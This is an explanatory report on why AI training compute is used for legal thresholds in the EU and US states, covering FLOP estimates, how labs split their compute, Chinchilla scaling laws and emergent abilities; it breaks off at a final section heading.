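# Why AI development depends on compute, and why training compute is hard to cut without losing capability

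## What training compute is and how laws use it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. It has grown about fourfold every year since 2010, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. Since 2023, governments in the United States and Europe have also used it to set legal thresholds. A company that trains a model with more operations than the threshold has to notify a regulator, test the model or publish safety information, while a company that stays below it mostly does not. These rules work only if powerful models take a great deal of computation to train and a company cannot easily get an equally powerful model with less. Supporters of the laws think both conditions hold, but critics doubt the second.

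### Operations, chips and speed

"Compute" commonly means either hardware, which includes the chips that do the arithmetic and the memory that holds the numbers, or the amount of calculation a task takes. The laws use the second meaning. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. The totals are so big that people write them as powers of ten. 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as much.

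Training compute is a total number of operations, while a chip's speed is rated in operations per second (FLOP/s). *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares the total amount of compute to the distance a car has traveled, so the chip's rating corresponds to the car's speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100, a processor built for AI work that can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second. One A100 running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations, and two would reach the same total in half a week. A developer therefore cannot get under a training threshold by using slower chips or by taking longer.

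Regulators can also set thresholds for computing speed. The first American compute rule, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, had a separate reporting duty for computing clusters that could perform more than a certain number of operations per second. The duty applied to anyone who owned such a cluster, however they used it. The thresholds discussed here apply to the total compute used to train one model.

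### From pretraining to use

A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement called the architecture. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training starts with pretraining, traditionally by far the largest stage. The model repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge body of text, and after each batch of predictions the training program adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Post-training follows, and includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the program scores the model's outputs and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

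Running the finished model is called inference. A single answer takes far less compute than a training run, but a popular service answers hundreds of millions of people, and the total can eventually exceed the training compute by several orders of magnitude.

The amount of compute that post-training adds depends on the model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, offers what it calls an educated guess for the largest model in Meta's Llama 3 family: about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP for supervised fine-tuning, or roughly 1% of pretraining. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model specialized in step-by-step reasoning, the study cites an estimate of about 20% of training compute. Published figures for "training compute" have usually covered only the final pretraining run. Leaving out post-training hardly matters when it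 adds 1%, but does matter at 20% or more, and the laws now in force count it too.

### The 6 × parameters × tokens estimate

For most language models, anyone who knows two numbers can estimate the pretraining compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of operations that training performs for each parameter on each token. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction by multiplying its input by the parameter and adding the result to a running sum, which takes 2 operations. A backward pass through the same network then calculates how to change the parameters. It involves two calculations, each about as large as the forward pass. One carries the error back from layer to layer, and the other finds how much each parameter contributed to it. These add 4 operations, for a total of 6.

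Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. So:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Erben and colleagues use the same figure for its pretraining. One A100 running at half its top speed would take about 7,700 years to do this much arithmetic, and 20,000 would take a little under five months. The total is almost four times the main European threshold and well under half the American one.

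Because the formula multiplies model size by the amount of training data, a small model can take more compute to train than a larger one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain the formula and credit it to a 2020 paper on scaling laws by Kaplan and colleagues. In one of the guidelines' anonymous examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which took about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another model had only 600 million parameters but trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission considers it an advantage that compute combines model size and amount of data into one number, so a regulator can set one threshold instead of two.

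The estimate fits "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters on each token, so for those it makes sense to count only the parameters used. The formula also leaves out some operations whose number grows with the length of text the model reads at once, but these are negligible for large models and ordinary text lengths.

A developer can instead estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they reached. The Commission's example is an image generator with a billion parameters that took 200,000 chip-hours on A100s. At a peak of 300 trillion operations per second per chip and 50% utilization, this comes to about 10^23 FLOP. The guidelines accept either method, as long as the provider believes the result is accurate to within 30%. When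 thresholds are a factor of ten apart, an error of that size doesn't affect which rules apply to most models, but it could for a model close to a threshold.

### Thresholds as a first filter

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a model or its developer comes under extra legal duties. Crossing it does not establish that the model is dangerous. Heim and Koessler, who defend thresholds, call compute a crude proxy for what a model can do and an even cruder one for the risk it poses. They still support using it because a company can estimate training compute before training, with little effort, and an outsider such as a cloud provider can check it without seeing the company's methods. Tests of what a model can do are more informative, but they can't be run until the model exists. Heim and Koessler would therefore use compute to determine which developers must notify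 the authorities and run evaluations, and use the evaluation results to determine which precautions are necessary. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* takes much the same position, that a threshold should serve as a filter and trigger scrutiny, with some way to update it.

The table gives the main thresholds as they stood in December 2026.

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Effect of crossing it | Status |
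|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Commission guidelines | 10^23, if the model also generates language, images or video | Indicates a general-purpose AI model | Guidelines not binding; the duties themselves have applied since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | Presumption of "high impact capabilities", and so of systemic risk | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | "Frontier model" | In force; enacted September 2025 |
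| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | "Frontier model" | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 | "Frontier model" | Enacted July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Notice to the federal government, with security measures and test results | Revoked |

The lower of the two European thresholds, 10^23 FLOP, appears in the Commission's guidelines but not in the AI Act. The Commission chose it because developers use roughly that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. It is only an indication that a model is general-purpose. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP does not qualify if it can only transcribe speech, and a model below the threshold does qualify if it can competently do a wide range of things.

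The act itself sets the higher threshold. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the official text as consolidated in July 2026, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to be as capable as the most advanced models. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A provider can argue, using benchmark results or forecasts, that its model does not match the most advanced ones, but it bears the burden of proof. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, and it can change the threshold to keep up with better algorithms or hardware.

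The American states left less room for judgment. California's law defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The definition has no procedure for exempting a model above the threshold or including one below it. Every developer of a frontier model must publish a transparency report when it releases the model and must report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue ("large frontier developers") must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

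The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adopt California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word. New York originally also used compute to decide which developers counted as large. A 2026 amendment replaced that test with California's revenue threshold and delayed enforcement to January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois added a requirement that large frontier developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2028.

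There is currently no federal compute threshold. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 when he took office. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, his more recent order sets up a voluntary scheme for frontier models, contains no compute figure, and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models it covers. According to the same article, only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations, and one projection puts the number at about 30 by 2027.

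California's 10^26 threshold may change. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the act's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to recommend changes that keep them in line with the frontier. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the act will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom proposed giving California emergency power to shut down AI systems, along with baseline safety standards and mandatory third-party oversight (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). The proposal is not law, but if its final version uses the current definition of a frontier model, crossing 10^26 will matter much more than it does now, when the main consequence is paperwork.

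### The argument in three claims

All of this assumes that a developer cannot simply slip under the number. Heim and Koessler list "difficulty of circumvention" among the features that make compute useful to regulators, and Erben and colleagues make the same point with the qualification that it holds "under the current training paradigm". Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. AI development needs compute throughout, from early experiments to pretraining, post-training and everyday use.
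2. Less training compute means a less capable model.
3. A company that wants to stay at the frontier therefore cannot easily avoid a threshold, because the way to avoid it is to train a weaker model.

Most of the disagreement is about the step from the second claim to the third. Heim and Koessler state the link between compute and capability "for a given model architecture and training algorithm", but developers change both all the time. They also choose better data, train models on the outputs of stronger ones and let finished models compute for longer before answering. The third claim holds only if the second remains true when developers can do all of these things. Heim and Koessler reply that better algorithms reduce the compute needed gradually and across the whole field, which makes them ordinary technical progress rather than a way for one company to avoid a rule. The strength of this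 reply depends on how gradual the progress turns out to be, and on whether a company can get far enough ahead of the field to build a frontier model while staying below the compute threshold.

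## The case that compute is needed at every stage

Hardly anyone disputes that AI development needs compute throughout. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* calls compute essential at every point in an AI system's life, from development to deployment. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) divides development into design, training and "enhancement", which is roughly post-training. A large developer in 2026 uses its chips for at least seven kinds of work: experiments, data preparation, pretraining, post-training, safety testing, serving users, and running its own models in-house to do research.

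### From experiments to a trained model

Before a large training run, a developer must choose how many layers the network will have, what data it will see and how many times, and how much each update will change the parameters. Developers cannot reliably work out the best choices on paper, so they train many small models that differ in one respect. They then retest the best variants at larger sizes, because an idea that helps a small model may not help a big one. Some trials fail, and some produce complete models that the company never releases. Finding better algorithms takes the same kind of experiment. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) found that the compute used to develop the more resource-intensive innovations doubled each year.

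Preparing the data takes compute too. A developer may run a small model over every document and keep only those that score well, or have a large model write new training text, known as synthetic data. Both uses require only the forward pass, which takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token read or written. A filter with a billion parameters that reads 15 trillion tokens uses 3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute used to pretrain Llama 3.1 405B. A model with 100 billion parameters that writes a trillion tokens of synthetic text uses about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. If the developer keeps only a tenth of what the model writes, producing a trillion usable tokens takes about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that the European AI Act counts synthetic data generation toward a model's training compute.

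Pretraining usually requires thousands of chips to work on one model at once and constantly exchange results, whereas a developer can spread experiments and data generation over many separate machines. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the resources going into AI, has estimated that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, needed between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the generation after the A100, for 90 to 165 days to train its GPT-4.5 model.

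In post-training, reinforcement learning takes more compute than fine-tuning because the model generates many attempts at each problem. It also tends to use chips less efficiently than pretraining, so the same number of operations takes more chip time. Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for OpenAI's first reasoning models, the o-series, could have used anywhere from 1% to 30% as much compute as training the models they were built on.

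### Testing, serving and in-house research

Safety testing mostly means running the model. Evaluators give it many tasks, for instance in hacking or biology, and count how many it completes. Other safety researchers study the model's internal activity (interpretability) or look for training methods that make it behave as its developers intend (alignment).

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) gives the one public figure for how much compute safety work takes at a frontier developer. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development (R&D) went to safety work, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Where AI agents did the research, the share was 12%. Anthropic classed work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally, which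 makes the figure conservative. The company also noted, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), that safety research usually takes less compute than training very large models, so a low share of compute need not mean an equally low share of staff or effort. The sample covers only one week, though, and the share would presumably fall in any week with a big training run.

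The next use is serving the public. Each token again takes about 2 operations per active parameter, meaning one that the model uses on that token. Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters and its users' requests and its answers add up to a trillion tokens a day:

2 × (100 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 2 × 10^23 FLOP per day

After 50 days the service has used 10^25 FLOP, which equals the main European training threshold, and after 500 days it has used 10^26. Neither total counts toward a training threshold. An H100's top speed is just under 10^15 operations per second. At a tenth of that speed, the service would keep about 23,000 H100s busy around the clock.

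Pretraining takes three times as many operations per token as inference, so a model of any size will have used as much compute for inference as for pretraining once it has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens would reach that point after processing 45 trillion more, which would take 45 days at the rate in the example.

Serving users also takes compute for more than the model they talk to. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies publish how they divide their compute. Their categories include a separate one for safeguard classifiers, models that check for misuse.

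Finally, developers run their own models in-house as programmers and research assistants. By August 2026, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. About 30,000 agents ran at any one time on the company's main internal platform. A monitor screened every action before an agent carried it out, and another system reviewed the records afterwards, so monitoring the agents also took compute.

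This last use is hard to classify as either developing a model or running one. Dean and Larsen's category of "internal inference" includes coding agents, evaluations and the practice attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning. All of these are technically inference, but they also help produce the next model.

### How companies divide their compute

Companies rarely disclose how much of their compute goes to each use. The best-known estimate is Epoch AI's for OpenAI in 2024, based on press reports of documents the company had shown to investors. It puts spending on R&D compute at $5 billion and on inference at $1.8 billion. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that 9.6% of the R&D figure, or about $500 million, went to the final training runs that directly produced the models OpenAI released. By these estimates, roughly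 7% of OpenAI's compute spending went to final training runs and 26% to running models for customers. The other two-thirds paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released.

The $5 billion figure for R&D compute includes a guess about research compute. The reports gave $1 billion for it but described that as part of a cost spread over "multiple years", so Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled it. Without the doubling, the final runs would make up 12% of R&D compute instead of 9.6%, which is still a small share. The investor documents also relied on projections for the last quarter of 2024, and the inference figure probably leaves out what Microsoft spent to run OpenAI's models in its own products.

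Denain and Wu then checked whether OpenAI was unusual. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and most of their models were public. Denain and Wu estimated the number of operations used to train each model, converted them to dollars using typical chip prices and efficiencies, and again found that final training runs made up a minority of the spending.

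Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (October 2026), the prospectus for its planned stock market listing, is a more recent source on the company. The percentages in the table come from *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, in which Tom's Hardware derived them from the filing.

| Company and period | Compute spending | Serving customers | R&D and internal use | Final training runs, as a share of R&D compute |
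|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $6.8 billion | 26% | 74% | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million (R&D only) | – | – | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million (R&D only) | – | – | 12.3% |
| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | $8.95 billion | At most 27%, plus up to 7% for free users | At least 66% | – |

All of these are shares of spending, and shares of operations would differ somewhat. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, either between runs or while someone looks for a bug, than during a final run, when a company keeps them as busy as it can. Final runs therefore probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

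Even as Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the maximum share of its chips that could have been serving customers fell from 44% to 27%, while the share used for R&D and other internal work rose from at least half to at least two-thirds. Its total compute spending reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

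Spending shows how much compute companies use, which may be more than they need, but there is some evidence that Anthropic's need is real. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes customer demand as consistently exceeding the compute available. In the third quarter Anthropic bought about $5 billion of short-term capacity, which a company with compute to spare would not have done, because it costs far more than capacity under Anthropic's long contracts. That purchase was the main reason Anthropic made an operating loss after a profitable second quarter, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*.

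MiniMax is evidence against this view, since it developed commercial models with about a thirty-fifth of OpenAI's R&D compute budget. However, it was behind the frontier and could learn from the companies there. Denain and Wu point out that a follower can skip much of the compute-intensive exploration by reading the leaders' publications, training on their models' outputs, or simply learning that something is possible. A follower should therefore use a larger share of its R&D compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, so the evidence from these companies is inconclusive. If the prediction is right, leaders use so much compute on experiments because they are first, and a follower needs much less to reach the same point later.

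### Compute beside data, algorithms and talent

Sastry and colleagues name three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and compute. They add a fourth input, the people who combine them. A developer needs all four, but progress doesn't always come from more compute. The researchers who created the transformer, the architecture behind most of today's language models, had about as much data and compute as others before them. Some specialized systems also do impressive things with very little compute. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that their focus on deep learning, which needs unusually large amounts of compute, biases them toward seeing compute as important.

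Compute is the most expensive input to AI development. It accounted for $18.8 billion of Anthropic's $34.5 billion in operating expenses from January to September 2026, CNN Chile reports. The company had only about 5,300 employees at the end of that period, and it had signed purchase and lease commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. But an input's cost is a poor measure of its importance. A published algorithm, for example, is free to copy and may save its users billions of dollars in chips.

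A better argument for treating compute as special is that it can partly replace the other inputs. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research suggesting that developers may run out of public text written by people between 2026 and 2032, but they can use compute to generate synthetic data. Agents, which also run on compute, now do work that used to require engineers. Financial Express reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. Better algorithms and data reduce the number of operations a developer needs, but they can't fully replace compute because the remaining operations still have to run on chips.

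Regulators, however, care about compute mainly because chips are physical objects. Data, algorithms and trained models are files or ideas, which people can copy at almost no cost while the original owner keeps them. A chip can be in only one place, and whoever controls it can keep others from using it. Large-scale training is hard to hide because it takes thousands of specialized chips in a data center that draws a great deal of power. A few companies also dominate the key steps in the chip supply chain, including chip design, manufacturing, and making the machines that print the finest circuit patterns. Sastry and colleagues conclude that compute is easier to detect, withhold and measure than the other inputs.

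Even outsiders can estimate a company's computing capacity fairly well. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. Epoch started from OpenAI's statement that its computing equipment used about 1.9 gigawatts. It assumed that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling at the time, then divided the power by what each type of server draws and converted the result into H100 equivalents. A second calculation, based on OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion in cloud spending and the going rental price of chips, gave 1.64 million.

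The two methods give less consistent results for Anthropic. Its reported cloud spending in 2025 was about 42% of OpenAI's, but OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic's power capacity was about three-quarters of its own. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year might explain the gap. An outsider can therefore estimate the scale correctly without the company's help, but a regulator who wanted more precision would have to ask for records.

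### Total compute and the size of a single run

The evidence so far concerns a company's total compute, but the laws set their thresholds on the compute that goes into one model. A large total does not show that any single training run must be large. A company could spend billions on experiments, serving customers and running in-house agents while training each of its models with a modest number of operations. The spending figures suggest this is feasible, since final training runs are already a small part of the total.

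OpenAI's fleet shows how loosely a company's total compute is connected to the size of its training runs. If 1.74 million H100s all worked on one model at 30% of their top speed, they would reach the American threshold of 10^26 operations in a little over two days. OpenAI could hardly link so many scattered chips for one run, but a tenth of them would need only about three weeks. A company with this much hardware could cross the threshold many times a year, or keep every run below it and still have plenty of use for its chips.

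OpenAI's total compute and the size of its flagship training run moved in opposite directions in 2025. Its power capacity roughly tripled that year, from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts, yet GPT-5, released in August, took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released in February. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had previously used about 100 times more training compute for each full generation of GPT. Epoch AI expected GPT-5 to be an exception and larger runs to return with GPT-6, but for at least one generation OpenAI put its growing supply of chips to other uses.

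The first claim is still useful to regulators, because a company that needs chips at every stage can't easily hide that it is a large AI developer. The claim supports controls on chip sales, reporting duties for data centers and perhaps rules based on a company's total compute. A threshold for individual models needs more specific evidence that cutting a model's training compute, while changing nothing else, makes that model worse.

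## The case that less training compute means a weaker model

Developers judge pretraining by how well a model predicts text it has not seen. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The average over many tokens is the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%, and a loss of 1 means about 37%. The case that less training compute means a weaker model has two steps, which are that less compute gives a higher loss and that a higher loss gives a less capable model.

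### The 2022 scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size, amount of data and compute. The best-known one comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens to find out how large a model should be for a fixed compute budget. Under a fixed budget, a larger model has to be trained on less text.

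They tried three methods. In the first, they trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and noted which run had the lowest loss at each amount of compute. In the second, they fixed nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP and varied the model's size within each. Models that were too small or too large for the budget both did worse, with a clear minimum in between. In the third, they fitted one formula to the final losses of all the runs:

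loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

| Symbol | Meaning | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | Number of parameters | – | – |
| D | Number of training tokens | – | – |
| E | Loss that no model can avoid | 1.69 | 1.8172 |
| A | Size of the penalty for having finitely many parameters | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | How fast that penalty shrinks as parameters are added | 0.34 | 0.3478 |
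| B | Size of the penalty for training on finitely many tokens | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | How fast that penalty shrinks as tokens are added | 0.28 | 0.3658 |

E is there because even a perfect model couldn't always predict which of several reasonable words a writer will pick. The other two terms make up the reducible loss, which a developer can lower with a bigger model or more data.

The last column comes from *Chinchilla Scaling*, an Epoch AI replication by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024). They didn't have the original data, so they recovered the loss of 240 runs from the colors of the dots in a chart from the 2022 paper. The published formula fit these points badly for two reasons. The 2022 paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at a typical dataset size. The fitting program had also stopped too early because it averaged the errors over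 the runs instead of adding them up, and the original team confirmed this. The early stop also explains why the paper's margins of error were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs.

The correction did not change the main practical advice, which is to increase parameters and tokens at about the same rate. All three of the original methods supported this, and the re-fit gives an optimum of around 20 tokens per parameter, whereas the faulty fit implied about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the results against various perturbations and also found that the advice holds up.

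### What a tenfold cut does to the loss

The formula contains model size and data but not compute, so it takes a short derivation to find out what less compute does.

1. Fix the training compute, C = 6 × N × D. Raising N by 1% then means lowering D by about 1%.
2. The 1% increase in N lowers the term A/N^α by about α percent, and the 1% decrease in D raises B/D^β by about β percent. At the best balance these two changes cancel, so α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.
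3. The two terms therefore keep the same ratio at every budget, and N^α grows in proportion to D^β.
4. Combined with C = 6ND, this means that the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)).
5. Putting either of these back into its term gives: reducible loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β)).

With the 2022 constants, the exponent is 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62 ≈ 0.154, so a tenfold cut in compute raises the reducible loss by about 42% (10^0.154 ≈ 1.42). With the re-fitted constants, the exponent is about 0.178 and the rise is 51%. The table applies the same calculation to other cuts. Its last column uses the re-fitted constants and starts from a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

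| Cut in training compute | Rise in reducible loss, 2022 fit | Rise in reducible loss, re-fit | Rise in total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| By half | 11% | 13% | 1% |
| Tenfold | 42% | 51% | 4% |
| Hundredfold | 103% | 127% | 10% |

Total loss changes so little because most of it is E, and it changes even less at higher budgets. Under the re-fit, the best use of 10^26 FLOP is to train a model with about 900 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens. A developer that drops to 10^25 FLOP, from the American threshold to the European one, would train a model with about 290 billion parameters on 5.8 trillion tokens. Its reducible loss again rises by 51%, but its total loss rises by less than 2%.

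The same exponents also imply that halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times as much compute under the re-fit and about 90 times as much under the 2022 constants.

These figures for 10^26 are a long extrapolation, since the largest of the nine fixed budgets was more than 30,000 times smaller. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at a large scale, and they noticed that the best model size seemed to grow a little more slowly at high budgets than their formula implied. But the general pattern is one of the better established in machine learning. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) note in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that scaling curves for loss span more than seven orders of magnitude.

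The formula also describes only well-tuned models. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), which derives the same expression for compute, tested for scaling laws in models with as few as 4 million parameters. With only 4 combinations of training settings tried at each size, no law was visible. With 64 it was visible, and with 256 it was accurate. Larger models were less sensitive to the choice of settings. The share of settings that came close to the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. So the law gives the best loss a developer can reach with a given amount of compute, and a developer who tunes poorly can do much worse.

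### From loss to capability

Whether a rise in loss of only 2% or 4% matters depends on how loss relates to performance on the tasks people care about.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) came closest to a controlled test in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same text, using the same architecture and tokenizer (the method of splitting text into tokens). They then tested the models on 12 sets of tasks in English and Chinese, including trivia, reading comprehension, school and professional exams, and math word problems. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on. Lourie and colleagues cite later work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that found the same correspondence across different architectures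 and tokenizers, as long as the pretraining data stayed fixed.

That makes loss a good summary of a model's general level, but it is much worse at predicting a particular skill. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing data on how task scores change with pretraining loss and found a close fit to a simple linear trend only 39% of the time. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could alter the trend completely. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes some tasks that improve steadily as models grow, some that level off and some that get worse. In tightly controlled settings, though, accuracy often follows a simple power law in training compute, according to work cited in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026).

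The second claim is that models become weaker overall, so the average matters more than the exceptions, and a regulator doesn't need to forecast every skill. Because individual skills change irregularly, a developer deciding whether to cut compute can estimate the model's final loss but can't reliably predict which abilities the model will lose.

### Abilities that appear abruptly

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Scores on tests of such an ability stay at the level of guessing over a wide range of training compute and then climb steeply.

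The classic example is arithmetic in GPT-3, the model OpenAI introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). OpenAI trained several sizes of the model and tested each on 2,000 random problems of each type, after showing it a few worked examples. The largest, with 175 billion parameters, solved every two-digit addition and 80.2% of the three-digit ones. The next largest, with 13 billion, solved about half of the two-digit problems. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) reports that it solved only 8% of the three-digit ones, and that a model with 6 billion parameters solved 1%. Memorization doesn't explain the results, because only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions turned up in the training data, and many of the wrong answers were the kind people give when they forget to carry a 1.

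The GPT-3 models differ in little besides size, which makes them useful to compare. Wei and colleagues put the training compute at 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP for the 13-billion-parameter model and 3.1 × 10^23 for the largest, about 13 times as much. If both read 300 billion tokens, the re-fitted formula gives losses of about 2.10 and 2.01, a gap of roughly 4%. These are only rough estimates, because the formula was fitted to DeepMind's models and OpenAI trained on different text. Still, they suggest that a few percent difference in loss can separate a model that can add three-digit numbers from one that can't.

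One reason gradual improvement can produce abrupt gains in ability is that many tasks need several things to go right at once. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a single mistake ruins the answer. As a model's accuracy on each step rises gradually from 70% to 90% to 98%, the share of such problems it solves rises from about 3% to 35% to 82%.

Schaeffer and colleagues made this a general objection in 2023, arguing in a passage quoted in *Emergence* (2025) that emergent abilities "appear due to the researcher's choice of metric" rather than to any fundamental change in the model. Progress looks sudden if a researcher gives credit only for exact answers, but it usually looks smooth with partial credit. There was already some evidence for this. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) had found that the loss on the correct answer to an arithmetic problem fell smoothly as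 GPT-3 models grew. Wei and colleagues checked six of the tasks they had called emergent and also saw the loss improve among small models whose scores were still close to chance.

They did not think the choice of measure explained everything. Some jumps occur on multiple-choice tasks, where there is no long answer to get almost right. Du and colleagues tested the objection on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects with four options each. Their models stayed at about 25%, no better than guessing, until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then started to improve. They found the same threshold when they replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the probability the model assigned to the right option. Math word problems and a Chinese exam collection also had thresholds around 2.2. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also rejects the claim that the jumps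 "evaporate" under a different measure, and points out that Schaeffer and colleagues set a very strict bar for counting a task as emergent.

Both views may be partly right. The 2020 paper on GPT-3-sized models describes a test in which the models had to name the first and second presidents of the United States. The smallest models gave almost no weight to the right answer. Larger ones answered with a president, but mostly gave George Washington for both questions. Only the largest told the two questions apart. The loss on the right answer improved smoothly as the models grew, but the change in their answers is hard to describe without talking about stages.

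Whichever side of this dispute is right, a developer that cuts training compute while using the same method might lose an ability altogether. Schaeffer and colleagues mainly question whether the jumps are predictable and whether anything unusual happens inside the model. They don't deny that GPT-3 went from failing at three-digit addition to mostly succeeding. And users often need the exact answer, because a sum that is nearly right is wrong, and a program with one bad line may not run. But the developer might lose nothing noticeable if the abilities it cares about are far from their thresholds. GPT-3 had already reached 100% on two-digit addition, so a slightly smaller version would probably have done just as well.

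### OpenAI's loss series

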